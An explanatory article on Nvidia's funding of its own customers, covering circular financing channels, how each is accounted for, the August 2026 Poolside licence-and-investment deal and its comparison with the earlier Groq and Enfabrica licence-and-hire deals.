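# Nvidia's Poolside deal and the debate over chipmakers funding their customers

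## Ways a chipmaker can fund its customers

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, also funds many of the companies that buy or rent them. Its August 2026 deal with the AI startup Poolside is one of a long series. This funding raises the question of how much of Nvidia's revenue reflects demand that would exist without it.

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier's money, or its promise to pay, helps a customer buy that supplier's products. According to the foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), a report on risks to the financial system, circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

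### Who pays whom

In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, Smith (2025) simplifies the industry to a chain in which chipmakers sell to cloud providers, which rent computing power to AI companies. Money flows in the opposite direction. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, pays Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft pays Nvidia for hardware. AI developers get their money from both users and investors.

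Cloud providers differ considerably in how easily they can pay. Microsoft, Google and Amazon, known as hyperscalers, have large profits from other businesses. GPU cloud companies such as CoreWeave, named for the graphics processing units that Nvidia sells, do little except buy AI chips and rent out their computing power, and they borrow heavily to do so. Data-center developers supply the land, the power connection and the empty building, or "shell", and collect rent from a cloud company or an AI developer. They don't have to buy chips themselves, but customers won't order chips without somewhere to install them.

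Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, with $48.7 billion from hyperscalers and $40.3 billion from everyone else. Sales to the second group, which includes GPU cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises, grew 138% in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew 102%. Nvidia expects the big cloud providers to keep securing land and power by themselves. It says it helps GPU cloud companies and AI developers because it believes they have plenty of demand but lack the credit standing to sign long contracts and borrow cheaply.

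These weaker buyers depend heavily on investors' money. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put venture funding for AI at more than $400 billion in the first half of 2026, with roughly 70% of it going to computing, Fortune (2026) reported. That would be some $280 billion. Kress offered the figure as a sign of strong demand, which it is, but it also means that many startups pay for computing with money from investors, possibly including Nvidia, rather than from their own revenue.

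### The main channels

Buying shares is the most direct way to fund a customer. The chipmaker pays when the investment closes, or in instalments if the contract sets conditions. The money returns as revenue once the customer orders chips, which can happen within weeks. If the customer rents its computing instead, it pays a cloud company, which buys the chips, often in advance and on the strength of the rental contract. The chipmaker shares in the gain if the customer does well, but if the customer fails, lenders and landlords are repaid before shareholders, so the chipmaker can lose its whole investment, though no more than that.

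An older method is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to customers, or guarantees their loans, so that they can buy its goods. Makers of telecom equipment did this on a large scale in the 1990s. A chipmaker can do it without sending any cash, by delivering chips and waiting for payment. It books the sale on delivery, and if the customer fails before paying, the chipmaker has to seek repayment alongside other creditors or take back used chips. Those chips will probably have lost value, because whatever caused the customer to fail is likely to have hurt other buyers too. Nvidia offers a mild form of this financing, which carries little risk because the credit is short-term and the borrowers are financially strong. Payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but the company has given some customers with investment-grade credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay for large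 data centers.

A lease moves more of the risk to the chipmaker, which pays to make the chips, keeps ownership of them and collects rent over several years. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, pointed out that under a plan for Nvidia to lease chips to OpenAI, Nvidia, not OpenAI, would have to record the chips' rapid loss of value as a cost. Nvidia would also be left with unwanted chips if demand for AI fell short.

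With a guarantee, also called a backstop, the chipmaker promises to pay a customer's lender or landlord if the customer does not. The chipmaker pays nothing at signing. Once the customer has borrowed from a bank or moved into a building and bought its chips, the chipmaker has its revenue, perhaps years before anyone knows whether the guarantee will cost it anything. If the customer defaults, the chipmaker covers the loss up to an agreed limit, and the lender or landlord bears only losses above that limit. Some customers set money aside to protect the chipmaker against part of this risk. Nvidia has guaranteed data-center leases for several GPU cloud companies, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion, and those companies have put $712 million in escrow against the guarantees.

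The customer benefits from cheaper borrowing. Startups financing data centers have often paid interest as high as 15%, according to Kahn, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared Nvidia's backing to parents co-signing a mortgage. He was talking about share purchases, which reassure lenders without binding Nvidia to repay them, so a guarantee is much closer to actual co-signing.

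A related promise, the residual value guaranty, covers an asset instead of a borrower. If the chips are worth less than an agreed amount, the chipmaker pays the difference. This matters to lenders who take chips as collateral, because they would have to sell those chips after a default. The US Federal Reserve observed in November 2026 that GPU makers often give such promises and often hold shares in the same borrowers, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

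The chipmaker can also promise to rent capacity that a GPU cloud company fails to sell. Nvidia promised this to CoreWeave in 2025, and in the quarter to July 2026 it introduced a broader version for selected partners. As Nvidia describes the agreements, the partner buys Nvidia's systems and Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity from it, typically for six years. The partner may withdraw that capacity at any time to sell it to someone else at a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers, or its own researchers, use the capacity. These commitments totaled $36 billion at the end of the quarter. Here again, the chipmaker sells the chips before it pays any rent. If the cloud company cannot find tenants, the chipmaker pays for computing it may not need, probably when new chips are also hard to sell. If the cloud company collapses, its lenders and shareholders would normally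 take the first losses, because the chipmaker has promised to pay for a service rather than to repay a debt.

Buying a licence is the form of funding that looks least like finance. The chipmaker buys the right to use a startup's technology and sometimes also hires its staff, as in the Poolside deal, which included a $6 billion software licence. The chipmaker pays on the dates set in the contract, and the startup never has to repay the money. Money the startup spends on computing may return to the chipmaker as revenue, but most of what it pays out to its shareholders will not. The chipmaker risks overpaying for the technology, but if the startup later fails, the chipmaker has no loan to lose and may keep the technology.

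### How the accounts record each payment

A chipmaker books a sale as revenue when it delivers the chips, regardless of where the customer's money came from. If the customer has not yet paid, the chipmaker records the amount owed as an asset called a receivable. Leases are the main exception to booking revenue on delivery. If the chipmaker keeps ownership and most of the risk, it records rent as it comes due and meanwhile writes down the value of the chips.

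Nvidia records shares in a customer as an asset on its balance sheet. It values shares in listed companies at the market price. Stakes in private companies make up most of a line called non-marketable securities, and Nvidia carries them at cost, less any impairment, with adjustments for "observable price changes". It usually writes up a stake when the startup sells similar shares at a higher price in a new funding round. Gains and losses on both kinds of stake go to "other income, net", so they affect net income but not revenue or operating profit. In the six months to July 26, 2026, they made up about a sixth of Nvidia's profit before tax.

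Guarantees are the least visible form of customer funding in a chipmaker's accounts. Nvidia classes its lease guarantees for GPU cloud companies as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else defaults, and reports their fair value as "not significant". Its maximum exposure is $3.5 billion, but fair value reflects the likely cost of the guarantees rather than the worst case, which appears only in the notes. The notes also disclose the rent-back commitments, which become expenses only as Nvidia receives the computing. A licence payment generally becomes an intangible asset, which the buyer writes down over its useful life, although a deal that brings over enough staff and know-how can count as the purchase of a business.

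As a result, the revenue from a deal and the cost of the support behind it can appear in different years and on different lines of the accounts. Kahn also noted that Nvidia considers many of its deals too small to report individually, even though together they may be significant. Nvidia is not alone in this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that the leases, contracts and guarantees of seven companies had grown faster than their debt. According to 樊's summary, the Federal Reserve worried that such companies could lose far more in a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest.

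### Why circular financing is normally legal

Round-tripping can look similar, but it consists of sham or near-sham transactions in which money goes out and comes back mainly to create the appearance of revenue. Smith gave the example of two startups that secretly agree to buy advertising space on each other's websites. Both report higher sales although neither is better off, and investors who look only at revenue may give them money they have not earned. The secret collusion makes this illegal. Smith added that something a little similar can happen legally and by accident.

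Kahn gave the real example of Global Crossing, a fiber-optic company. Around the turn of the century, Global Crossing and other companies made deals, often at the end of a quarter, in which one company paid another for services and the other agreed to buy equipment of exactly equal value. Global Crossing went bankrupt, and its executives paid large legal settlements.

In an ordinary circular deal, the customer takes delivery of chips it means to use, and the parties don't hide the link between the investment and the purchase. Suppliers are allowed to invest in their customers, and customers are allowed to spend the money with their suppliers. Under US accounting rules, if a seller pays a customer and gets nothing distinct in return, or pays more than the thing is worth, it has to subtract the payment or the excess from its revenue. So a chipmaker that knowingly overpaid for a customer's shares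 would in effect be giving a discount on its chips, and should report it as one. It is hard for an outsider to verify whether the chipmaker overpaid when the shares are in a private startup and the price was negotiated.

Even when a sale of working chips is legal and fully disclosed, the question about demand remains, because the sale might never have happened without the seller's money.

### An invented example

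Suppose a chipmaker earns a gross margin of 75%, close to the 74.8% that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 25, 2026. It buys $10 of shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends $8 of that on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $2 to make. The chipmaker books $8 of revenue and $6 of gross profit. Its cash falls by $4, because it paid $10 for the shares and $2 for production and took in $8. It also holds a stake worth $10.

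The table shows what happens if the stake changes in value, or if the chipmaker instead guarantees a $10 bank loan to the same lab. It ignores taxes, fees, interest and overheads.

| What happens | Revenue | Gross profit | Other income | Profit before tax | Change in cash | Stake held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake stays at $10 | $8 | $6 | $0 | $6 | −$4 | $10 |
| Stake rises to $15 | $8 | $6 | +$5 | $11 | −$4 | $15 |
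| Stake falls to zero | $8 | $6 | −$10 | −$4 | −$4 | $0 |
| Guaranteed loan, lab repays | $8 | $6 | $0 | $6 | +$6 | none |
| Guaranteed loan, lab defaults and the bank recovers nothing | $8 | $6 | −$10 | −$4 | −$4 | none |

If the lab's next funding round lifts the stake to $15, the chipmaker reports $11 of profit on a deal that has so far cost it $4 in cash. The $5 gain is real if the chipmaker can sell the shares at that price. If the stake becomes worthless, the $10 write-off erases the gross profit and leaves a $4 loss, but the $8 of revenue stays in the accounts for the quarter when the chips shipped.

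The guarantee looks much better at first because the bank supplies the money, leaving the chipmaker $6 up in cash with almost no sign of its exposure on its balance sheet. But if the lab defaults and the bank recovers nothing, the chipmaker ends up $4 down, the same as with the worthless stake. If the bank recovered $3 by selling the lab's chips, the chipmaker would owe $7 and end up $1 down. Unlike a shareholder, it gets no part of the gain if the lab succeeds.

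The high margin makes this kind of support tempting, because the chipmaker gets a $10 stake and an $8 sale for $4 in cash. But that figure assumes the chips would not otherwise have been made. If another customer was waiting to buy them with its own money, the chipmaker could have had the same $8 of revenue and gained $6 in cash instead of spending $4, so backing the lab cost it the full $10. Nvidia reported supply constraints in its July quarter, so other buyers were plausibly waiting for at least some of its chips.

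## The Poolside deal of August 2026

Poolside trained its AI models on Nvidia chips, using money from investors that included Nvidia. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay the startup $6 billion for a software licence and another $1 billion for shares. Poolside plans to give the $6 billion to its shareholders, so little of the $7 billion total is likely to be spent on Nvidia chips. An earlier plan, which collapsed around the end of 2025, would have been a much clearer case of circular financing.

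### How Poolside lost its chips

Jason Warner and Eiso Kant founded Poolside in San Francisco in April 2023, according to *The Model Factory*, a page on the company's website. Warner had been chief technology officer of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and had overseen the launch of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, according to Contrary Research. Kant had already failed with a startup that trained neural networks to write code. In *Inside the Model Factory*, a July 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, he said he spent four or five years and $12 million of investors' money on it at a time when "no one cared".

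Poolside raised $500 million in 2024 at a $3 billion valuation, in a round that included Nvidia. Poolside wanted to automate coding, particularly for governments and defense companies, according to the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*.

The founders came to believe that a shortage of electricity and data centers would hold them back more than anything else. In October 2025 they announced two arrangements with CoreWeave, the GPU cloud company. CoreWeave would provide Poolside with a cluster of more than 40,000 GB300 chips, then among Nvidia's newest, and Poolside would develop Project Horizon, a 2-gigawatt data-center campus in West Texas, with CoreWeave as its anchor tenant. Poolside would therefore be both CoreWeave's customer and its landlord. In a post that the American Public Power Association quoted, the founders wrote that the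 chips would start coming online in December 2025 and that CoreWeave would lease the first 250 megawatts of the campus for 15 years. Data Center Frontier's *How CoreWeave and Poolside Are Teaming Up in West Texas* presented the partnership as a blueprint for anyone who wants to train models with trillions of parameters, since that takes a power supply as well as chips.

Poolside set out to raise $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, four times its 2024 valuation. Nvidia was looking to invest at least $500 million, and as much as $1 billion if Poolside raised the rest of the round, according to *Nvidia is reportedly investing up to $1 billion in Poolside*, an article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

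Both the cluster and the funding round fell through, and accounts differ on why. The Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Poolside could not bring the first chips online by CoreWeave's deadline, after which the two companies ended their contract. It called the stalled round a further setback and reported that potential investors doubted Poolside could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Poolside blamed only the fundraising. In an August 2026 letter to its investors, quoted in TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, the company wrote that it had had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster due online in January, and that "we didn't close it in time, and we lost the cluster." CoreWeave told the Financial Times only that the companies had chosen "different paths for their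 own strategic and timing reasons".

These accounts may well be compatible, because a startup that was $2 billion short would have struggled to meet any deadline. They differ on how far Poolside was responsible for the failure. The managers who wrote the letter were explaining themselves to their shareholders, which is a reason for caution, but some of those shareholders would have known from their own dealings whether a $2 billion round had failed.

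Poolside then talked to Google about 400 megawatts of capacity at Horizon, but those talks were no longer active by the spring of 2026, according to one person familiar with Google's position. Poolside had also split its data-center business into a separate firm, Poolside Infrastructure Company. In August, TNW reported that this firm was building a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Texas.

### The Laguna models

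Poolside kept training on the older Nvidia chips it had. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models. Laguna M.1 was trained on 6,144 Nvidia H200 chips, and the smaller Laguna XS.2 on 2,048. Both models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each piece of text, which makes them cheaper to run. M.1 uses 23.4 billion of its 225.8 billion parameters at a time, and XS.2 uses 3 billion of its 33.4 billion. Poolside published the weights of XS.2 for anyone to use.

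A third model, the 118-billion-parameter Laguna S, followed in July. The hosts of Latent Space were impressed that on some benchmarks it outscored a model nearly ten times its size from the startup Thinking Machines. Poolside claimed only that M.1 and XS.2 were competitive with open models of a similar size.

Poolside's small models were good, but they did not solve its problem of scale. Poolside wrote in its letter that it could have built a rival to the best models with 10,000 to 20,000 GB300 chips, but that staying at the frontier in 2027 would take a cluster more than ten times larger. By that estimate, even the 40,000 chips it lost would have been too few in 2027.

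### The terms

Newcomer, a newsletter about startups and venture capital, broke the story on August 20 from the investor letter, and Bloomberg and The Information then confirmed it, according to Forkast. Nvidia pays $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Model Factory, Poolside's system for developing its models, which Poolside can still license to others. Nvidia also offers jobs to 109 Poolside employees and invests $1 billion in the company at a $12 billion pre-money valuation, which would buy it about 7.7% of Poolside ($1 billion out of $13 billion) on top of whatever it already owned. The founders stay, and Poolside intends to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027.

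Poolside insisted in the letter that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". (An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly for its staff.) But in July Kant had said there were fewer than 70 researchers and another 35 engineers on the team, so 109 offers would cover nearly everyone who builds the models. In *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权，另投10亿美元并吸纳百余名员工*, 杨 reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that Nvidia had made similar deals with the chip startups Groq and Enfabrica, and that some lawmakers see the structure as a way around merger review.

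The $12 billion valuation is odd because Poolside couldn't complete a round at that price in late 2025, when it had its whole team and the prospect of 40,000 chips. Eight months later, Nvidia accepted the same valuation for a company that might be about to lose most of its model builders, and according to 杨 it does not include the licence fee. Poolside had released the Laguna models in the meantime, and Nvidia's new shares may carry protections that ordinary shares lack. Still, Nvidia seems to have been the only buyer at that price.

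Jason Lemkin, Rory O'Driscoll and Harry Stebbings, three technology investors who discussed the deal for SaaStr, a site about the software business, valued the whole outcome at $9 billion, half of the combined $18 billion licence fee and valuation. Stebbings, who owns Poolside shares, estimated that the deal was worth about 15 times the original investment.

### What Model Factory does

Kant argues that building a model is 90% engineering. He says that when Poolside started, researchers in the field relied on scripts and data pipelines they had patched together. Poolside hired specialists in large computer systems and had them build one system for the whole process, from raw web pages to finished model.

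Poolside starts by collecting web pages and code, filtering out duplicates and poor material, and adding synthetic text written by other models. It streams this data in during training, so training can begin while the rest of the data is still being prepared. A researcher specifies the mix of sources, such as 20% from one and 10% from another. Many other developers package the finished dataset and copy it to every machine in the training cluster, and they have to package and copy it again after any correction. Poolside also keeps its old data unchanged, so if a model behaves badly, a researcher can trace any token (a word or part of a word) back to the document it came from.

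Poolside runs 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month, so it needs an efficient way to assign them to chips. Its first scheduler cleared entire machines to make room for an urgent job, which threw out unrelated work, and it could take tens of minutes to place a new job. The replacement interrupts the jobs that would lose the least work, and consistently places new ones in under a minute.

Poolside trains its models with a program called Titan, which splits a model across thousands of chips and keeps them calculating while they exchange results. In *Titan, the Model Factory's furnace*, Rowell and Kant describe using it on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. After the main training, Poolside trains the model on examples of good work and then applies reinforcement learning. For coding, this can mean running programs the model writes and rewarding it when they work.

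Cheap experiments pay off when Poolside has to choose settings for an expensive run. The learning rate, for instance, controls how much each training step changes the model. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training wastes computing. For XS.2, Poolside tested four sizes of small model with six learning rates and five amounts of data, and fitted a formula to the best results:

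learning rate = 10^4.488 × N^−0.4639 × D^−0.2661

Here N is the number of parameters in use at a time and D is the number of training tokens. Under this formula, doubling N lowers the best learning rate by about 27%, and doubling D by about 17%. Adjusted for how many tokens XS.2 processed per step, the formula gave a rate of about 0.00055, and Poolside used 0.0005 to be safe.

Poolside says XS.2 took five weeks from the start of training to release and Laguna S took eight, compared with about six months for earlier models. But XS.2 was a small model that reused much of the work on M.1. Nvidia reportedly wants to build an open model with a trillion parameters, more than four times as many as M.1, which had trouble with unstable training. It is therefore uncertain how much of the speed would carry over to a model that large.

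Poolside has published much of this method, so it is unclear what is left to license. The licence presumably covers the code itself, but a comparison Kant made on Latent Space suggests that the staff matter at least as much. He said that someone who had spent a decade at Foxconn, the electronics manufacturer, could rebuild it because they had seen every decision behind it, whereas a visitor would have "no chance". If the $6 billion is mainly for the people, it comes to about $55 million for each of the 109.

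### Why Nvidia wants its own open models

The Poolside engineers would work on Nemotron, Nvidia's existing family of open-weight models. Nvidia wants to build one of the most capable open-weight models in the world, able to compete with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026). In March 2026, Nvidia formed a Nemotron coalition with other AI companies, including Mistral and Perplexity, to share data, expertise and computing (권, *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수*, 2026).

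A developer earns little directly from a model that anyone can download, and Kant admitted in July that Poolside didn't fully know how to build a business on open models. This is less of a problem for Nvidia, because everyone who runs such a model needs chips. Chen Jing, a vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Tao (2026) that capable open models make AI easier to adopt, and that Nvidia sells more chips as models spread (*Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times). O'Driscoll likewise told SaaStr that money for Poolside leads to more use of open models on Nvidia hardware. According to 杨, Nvidia also wants to keep a few large companies from controlling AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the US needs an open ecosystem that reaches every part of the economy.

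At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would recover the $6 billion fee from $8 billion of additional chip sales, less than it sold in an average week of the quarter to October 2026. A company that switches from an OpenAI model to Nemotron on the same Nvidia chips adds nothing to Nvidia's sales, and could reduce them if Nemotron needs less computing. Nvidia profits from the deal only if cheap models attract enough new use or draw work away from models that run on other companies' chips.

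There is some sign of demand for open models. Stebbings cited data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that open-weight models handled roughly 68% of the tokens. But O'Driscoll expected the best closed models to keep most of the revenue.

Nemotron would also compete with models sold by several of Nvidia's biggest customers, which Gear Live called "an uncomfortable place for a supplier to stand". OpenAI and Anthropic use income from their closed models to help pay for computing, so a free model of nearly the same quality could leave them with less money to pay Nvidia. The competition also gives them another reason to look for other chip suppliers, though they can't easily leave Nvidia while chips are scarce. Nvidia had already taken sides to some extent. Palazzolo's *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* described it as the investor driving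 most of the new research labs that hope to outflank OpenAI and Anthropic.

This strategy explains why Nvidia might want Poolside's engineers better than it explains the price. According to TNW, Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that it wasn't clear why Nvidia was paying such a large fee. Lemkin said Nvidia spends on startups in general because it has about $70 billion of free cash flow this year and no overall thesis about where to put it. O'Driscoll saw more purpose in the spending but would have kept more of the cash in reserve.

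### Where the $7 billion goes

Poolside passes the licence fee on to its shareholders, including Nvidia, which therefore gets a little of its own money back. Even if Nvidia had bought the whole $500 million round in 2024, it would own only about a sixth of the company and collect about $1 billion of the $6 billion. Other investors joined that round, so its share is probably much lower. TNW also counts an Nvidia commitment of up to $1 billion from October 2025, but the Financial Times described that investment as still under discussion when the later round stalled, so Nvidia probably never paid it.

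What Nvidia receives this way does not count as revenue. Other shareholders may invest some of their payout in AI startups that rent Nvidia chips. The link to Nvidia is very weak, because they can spend the money on anything and almost any payment to technology investors could end up in such startups.

Only the $1 billion investment stays in Poolside, where it could pay for computing. If Poolside rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company, the cloud company keeps part of the money for electricity, buildings, interest and profit, and spends the rest on chips. So at most $1 billion could return to Nvidia as revenue, and the likely figure is much lower. Poolside may not need much computing once its model builders have left. The founders wrote that they were "not ready to share the updated vision", but they argued in the letter that future value lies in problems such as curing cancer, where progress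 depends on real-world experiments. A company doing such work might spend as much on laboratories as on GPUs.

The table sets the August deal beside the failed plan of 2025.

| Payment by Nvidia | Where the money goes | Most that could return to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026: $6 billion licence fee | Poolside's shareholders | About $1 billion, as a payout on Nvidia's own shares |
| 2026: $1 billion for new shares | Poolside | $1 billion, as chip revenue |
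| 2025 plan: up to $1 billion for new shares | Poolside, then CoreWeave | $1 billion, as chip revenue, plus up to $1 billion of other investors' money |

Under the 2025 plan, Nvidia would have supplied up to half of a $2 billion round that Poolside needed to pay for CoreWeave's cluster of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's investment would also have helped bring in another $1 billion or more from other investors, most of it meant for the same cluster. This plan closely fits the definition of circular financing. In the August deal, only the $1 billion for shares fits it, and even then the reported terms do not require Poolside to buy computing.

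The failed plan also shows how hard it is to say whether such funding creates demand. CoreWeave lost Poolside as a customer but told the Financial Times that demand "remains relentless", which suggests that it could find another tenant for the chips. If so, Nvidia's investment would have changed who used the chips but not how many Nvidia sold. Nvidia's offer to invest also wasn't enough to keep the plan alive, because its full contribution depended on other investors joining, and they didn't. Lemkin took the episode as a sign that "infinite capitalism is not as infinite as it looks", even with Nvidia apparently funding everyone.

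The sums are small relative to Nvidia's revenue, which was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 26, 2026, or slightly more than $1 billion a day. If all of the new investment in Poolside came back as chip sales, it would add about one day's revenue. The whole $7 billion is about 7% of that quarter's revenue. The $2 billion that Poolside tried to raise in 2025 was about 3.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October of that year, when the company was smaller.

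The 109 engineers may matter more to chip demand than the $1 billion. Training a trillion-parameter Nemotron model takes a lot of computing, so a bigger research team would give Nvidia a use for the capacity it has promised to rent back from cloud companies. Nvidia would then have booked revenue on chips that it later paid to use itself. That arrangement is not part of the reported deal, but it would be more circular than anything in the licence. Gear Live similarly argued that Nemotron gives Nvidia somewhere to use its own GPUs if outside demand weakens.

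None of the commentators named here called the Poolside deal circular. They mostly discussed its price, its strategy and its resemblance to a takeover. O'Driscoll came closest, saying that Nvidia's "OpenAI-style deals" bring it a customer, revenue and insurance for its ecosystem all at once, but this was praise for other deals.

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, when news of the deal broke. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists an agreement to buy Hugging Face among the main points of Nvidia's November 17 earnings filing, but not the Poolside deal. The Hugging Face purchase fits the same strategy, since Hugging Face runs the best-known site for publishing and downloading open models. The Poolside licence should have little effect on Nvidia's profits. If Nvidia wrote off the $6 billion evenly over five years, for example,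 the cost would be $300 million a quarter, or about 0.3% of its October-quarter revenue. If it had to treat the deal as the purchase of a business, part of the price would become goodwill, which companies write down only when its value falls.

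## Groq and Enfabrica: earlier deals to license technology and hire staff

Nvidia made two similar deals before Poolside. In September 2025 it paid more than $900 million to license technology from the chip startup Enfabrica and hire some of its staff. In December it did the same with Groq, which designs a rival type of AI chip. The price was $20 billion according to most reports, but the figure in Nvidia's accounts is $17 billion. In a licence-and-hire deal, as these are known, the buyer does not take over the startup.

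Groq and Enfabrica designed chips, whereas Poolside trained models on Nvidia's chips, so the earlier deals did little to fund Nvidia's customers. The Groq deal instead raised the concern that Nvidia had absorbed a competitor without merger review.

### Enfabrica

Enfabrica designs chips that connect large numbers of AI chips, and a system that lets data centers use cheaper memory. Nvidia first invested in it in 2023, as part of a $125 million funding round. *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia* (Shibu, 2025) cites a CNBC report that Nvidia paid $900 million in cash and stock to license Enfabrica's technology and hire its chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and several other employees. That is about one and a half times the roughly $600 million at which investors had valued the whole company in November 2024.

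According to TNW, short for The Next Web, Enfabrica continued to operate after the deal. TNW gave no valuation for what was left.

### Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. It calls them language processing units and says they can run large language models with as little as a tenth of the energy GPUs use. Two US senators, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), repeated that claim in a letter to Nvidia. The Information reported that investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion a few months before the deal, and called the company one of the best-funded startups challenging Nvidia in inference.

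Nvidia and Groq announced their deal on December 24, 2025. CNBC had just reported that Nvidia was buying Groq outright, but a source close to the matter told the news agency AFP that no sale had taken place, according to SpaceDaily. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reported that Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and planned to build it into future products. Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia, and Simon Edwards took over as Groq's chief executive.

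Nvidia has said only that it hired "certain Groq employees". *Nvidia Groq Update*, a post on the personal blog ossa-ma, put the number at about 550, or 90% of the staff. If that is right, Groq lost far more people than the 109 Nvidia wanted from Poolside.

Groq's shareholders received large payouts even though they sold no shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Nvidia paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). By July 26, 2026, Nvidia had paid $2.9 billion of that $4 billion, leaving about $1 billion.

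The $3 billion gap between this total and the reported $20 billion may be stock for the employees who moved to Nvidia. According to ossa-ma, Nvidia replaced employees' unvested Groq shares with its own stock, which vests over time. Accounting rules generally treat stock earned through future work as pay, so it would not count towards the purchase price.

Groq kept GroqCloud, a service that lets developers run AI models on its chips. It set out to raise $650 million to rebuild, and by August 2026 it had closed a $350 million round at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia among the investors. That valuation was about half of what it had been before the deal, which is high for a company that had lost its founder and perhaps nine-tenths of its staff. But because Nvidia took part, the valuation is weaker evidence of what independent investors thought Groq was worth.

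The table compares the two deals with Poolside.

| | Enfabrica | Groq | Poolside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to Nvidia | Maker of parts used alongside AI chips | Rival | Customer |
| Price of licence and hiring | Over $900 million | $17 billion | $6 billion |
| Who moved | Chief executive and several others | Founder, president and reportedly most of the staff | 109 staff received offers, founders stay |
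| Who was paid | Split not reported | Shareholders and employees | Shareholders |
| Last completed valuation before the deal | $600 million | $6.9 billion | $3 billion |
| Valuation afterwards | Not reported | $3.5 billion | $12 billion |

In all three cases, Nvidia paid more for a licence and staff than investors' last valuation of the whole company. Groq's and Poolside's shareholders could collect a takeover price and still keep their shares, so they had little reason to insist on a normal sale.

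TNW described buying a stake as part of the pattern, but the timing varied. Nvidia invested in Enfabrica two years before their deal, and in Groq eight months after theirs. The Poolside deal was the only one that combined the licence with new shares. TNW put Nvidia's total commitment across the three deals at about $27 billion. Using the Groq price from Nvidia's accounts lowers the total to about $24 billion.

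### Why paying a rival is not customer funding

The Groq deal was not circular financing, because Groq offered an alternative to Nvidia's chips rather than buying them. Groq's shareholders and employees can spend Nvidia's $17 billion on anything, and any money that stayed in the company would more likely pay for Groq's own chips than for Nvidia's.

The deal gave Nvidia a product to sell. In March 2026, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced Groq 3 LPX, an inference processor that uses Groq's technology. Nvidia (2026) reported in August that the processor was in full production. The payment therefore resembles research spending more than customer finance. It was nearly as large as the $18.5 billion that Nvidia spent on research and development in the year to January 2026.

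Nvidia's investment in Groq's August round could become customer funding if Groq started equipping its cloud service with these new Nvidia processors. But the whole round equaled only about a third of Nvidia's revenue for one day.

The deal may also have increased Nvidia's sales by weakening a competitor. OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some inference work, but the talks ended after Nvidia announced its deal, according to Warren and Blumenthal. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. OpenAI needed so much computing, though, that it might have used both suppliers and bought just as much from Nvidia if Groq had stayed independent. If Nvidia did win an order that Groq would have received, the harm is less competition and probably higher prices, rather than demand created by Nvidia's money, because OpenAI needed the computing anyway.

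Enfabrica is less clear-cut because its chips helped Nvidia's main business, since data centers could install them alongside Nvidia's GPUs, but also overlapped with the networking equipment that Nvidia sells. Enfabrica was not a major buyer of AI chips.

### How Nvidia accounted for Groq

In its February 2026 earnings release, Nvidia (2026) called the deal a "non-exclusive licensing agreement", but most of the value it recorded in its financial statements was goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill, 85% of the total, and $2.5 billion for the technology, based on what it would cost to recreate. It attributed the goodwill mainly to Groq's workforce and the future development of the technology. The goodwill from this deal was more than twice the roughly $6.4 billion that Nvidia had on its books from all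 its other acquisitions.

Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it buys a business. If it buys a group of assets, it divides the whole price among them. Technology and a team able to develop it can count as a business, even if the buyer doesn't acquire a company. Nvidia first checks whether nearly all the value lies in a single asset or a group of similar ones, in which case it has bought assets. The Groq technology made up only 15% of the value.

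Nvidia almost certainly booked the Groq deal as a business combination, the accounting term for buying a business, though its note on the deal never uses the term. Nvidia recorded goodwill, and the note explains why the company left out pro forma results, which show how the two businesses would have performed together. The rules require those results only for business combinations.

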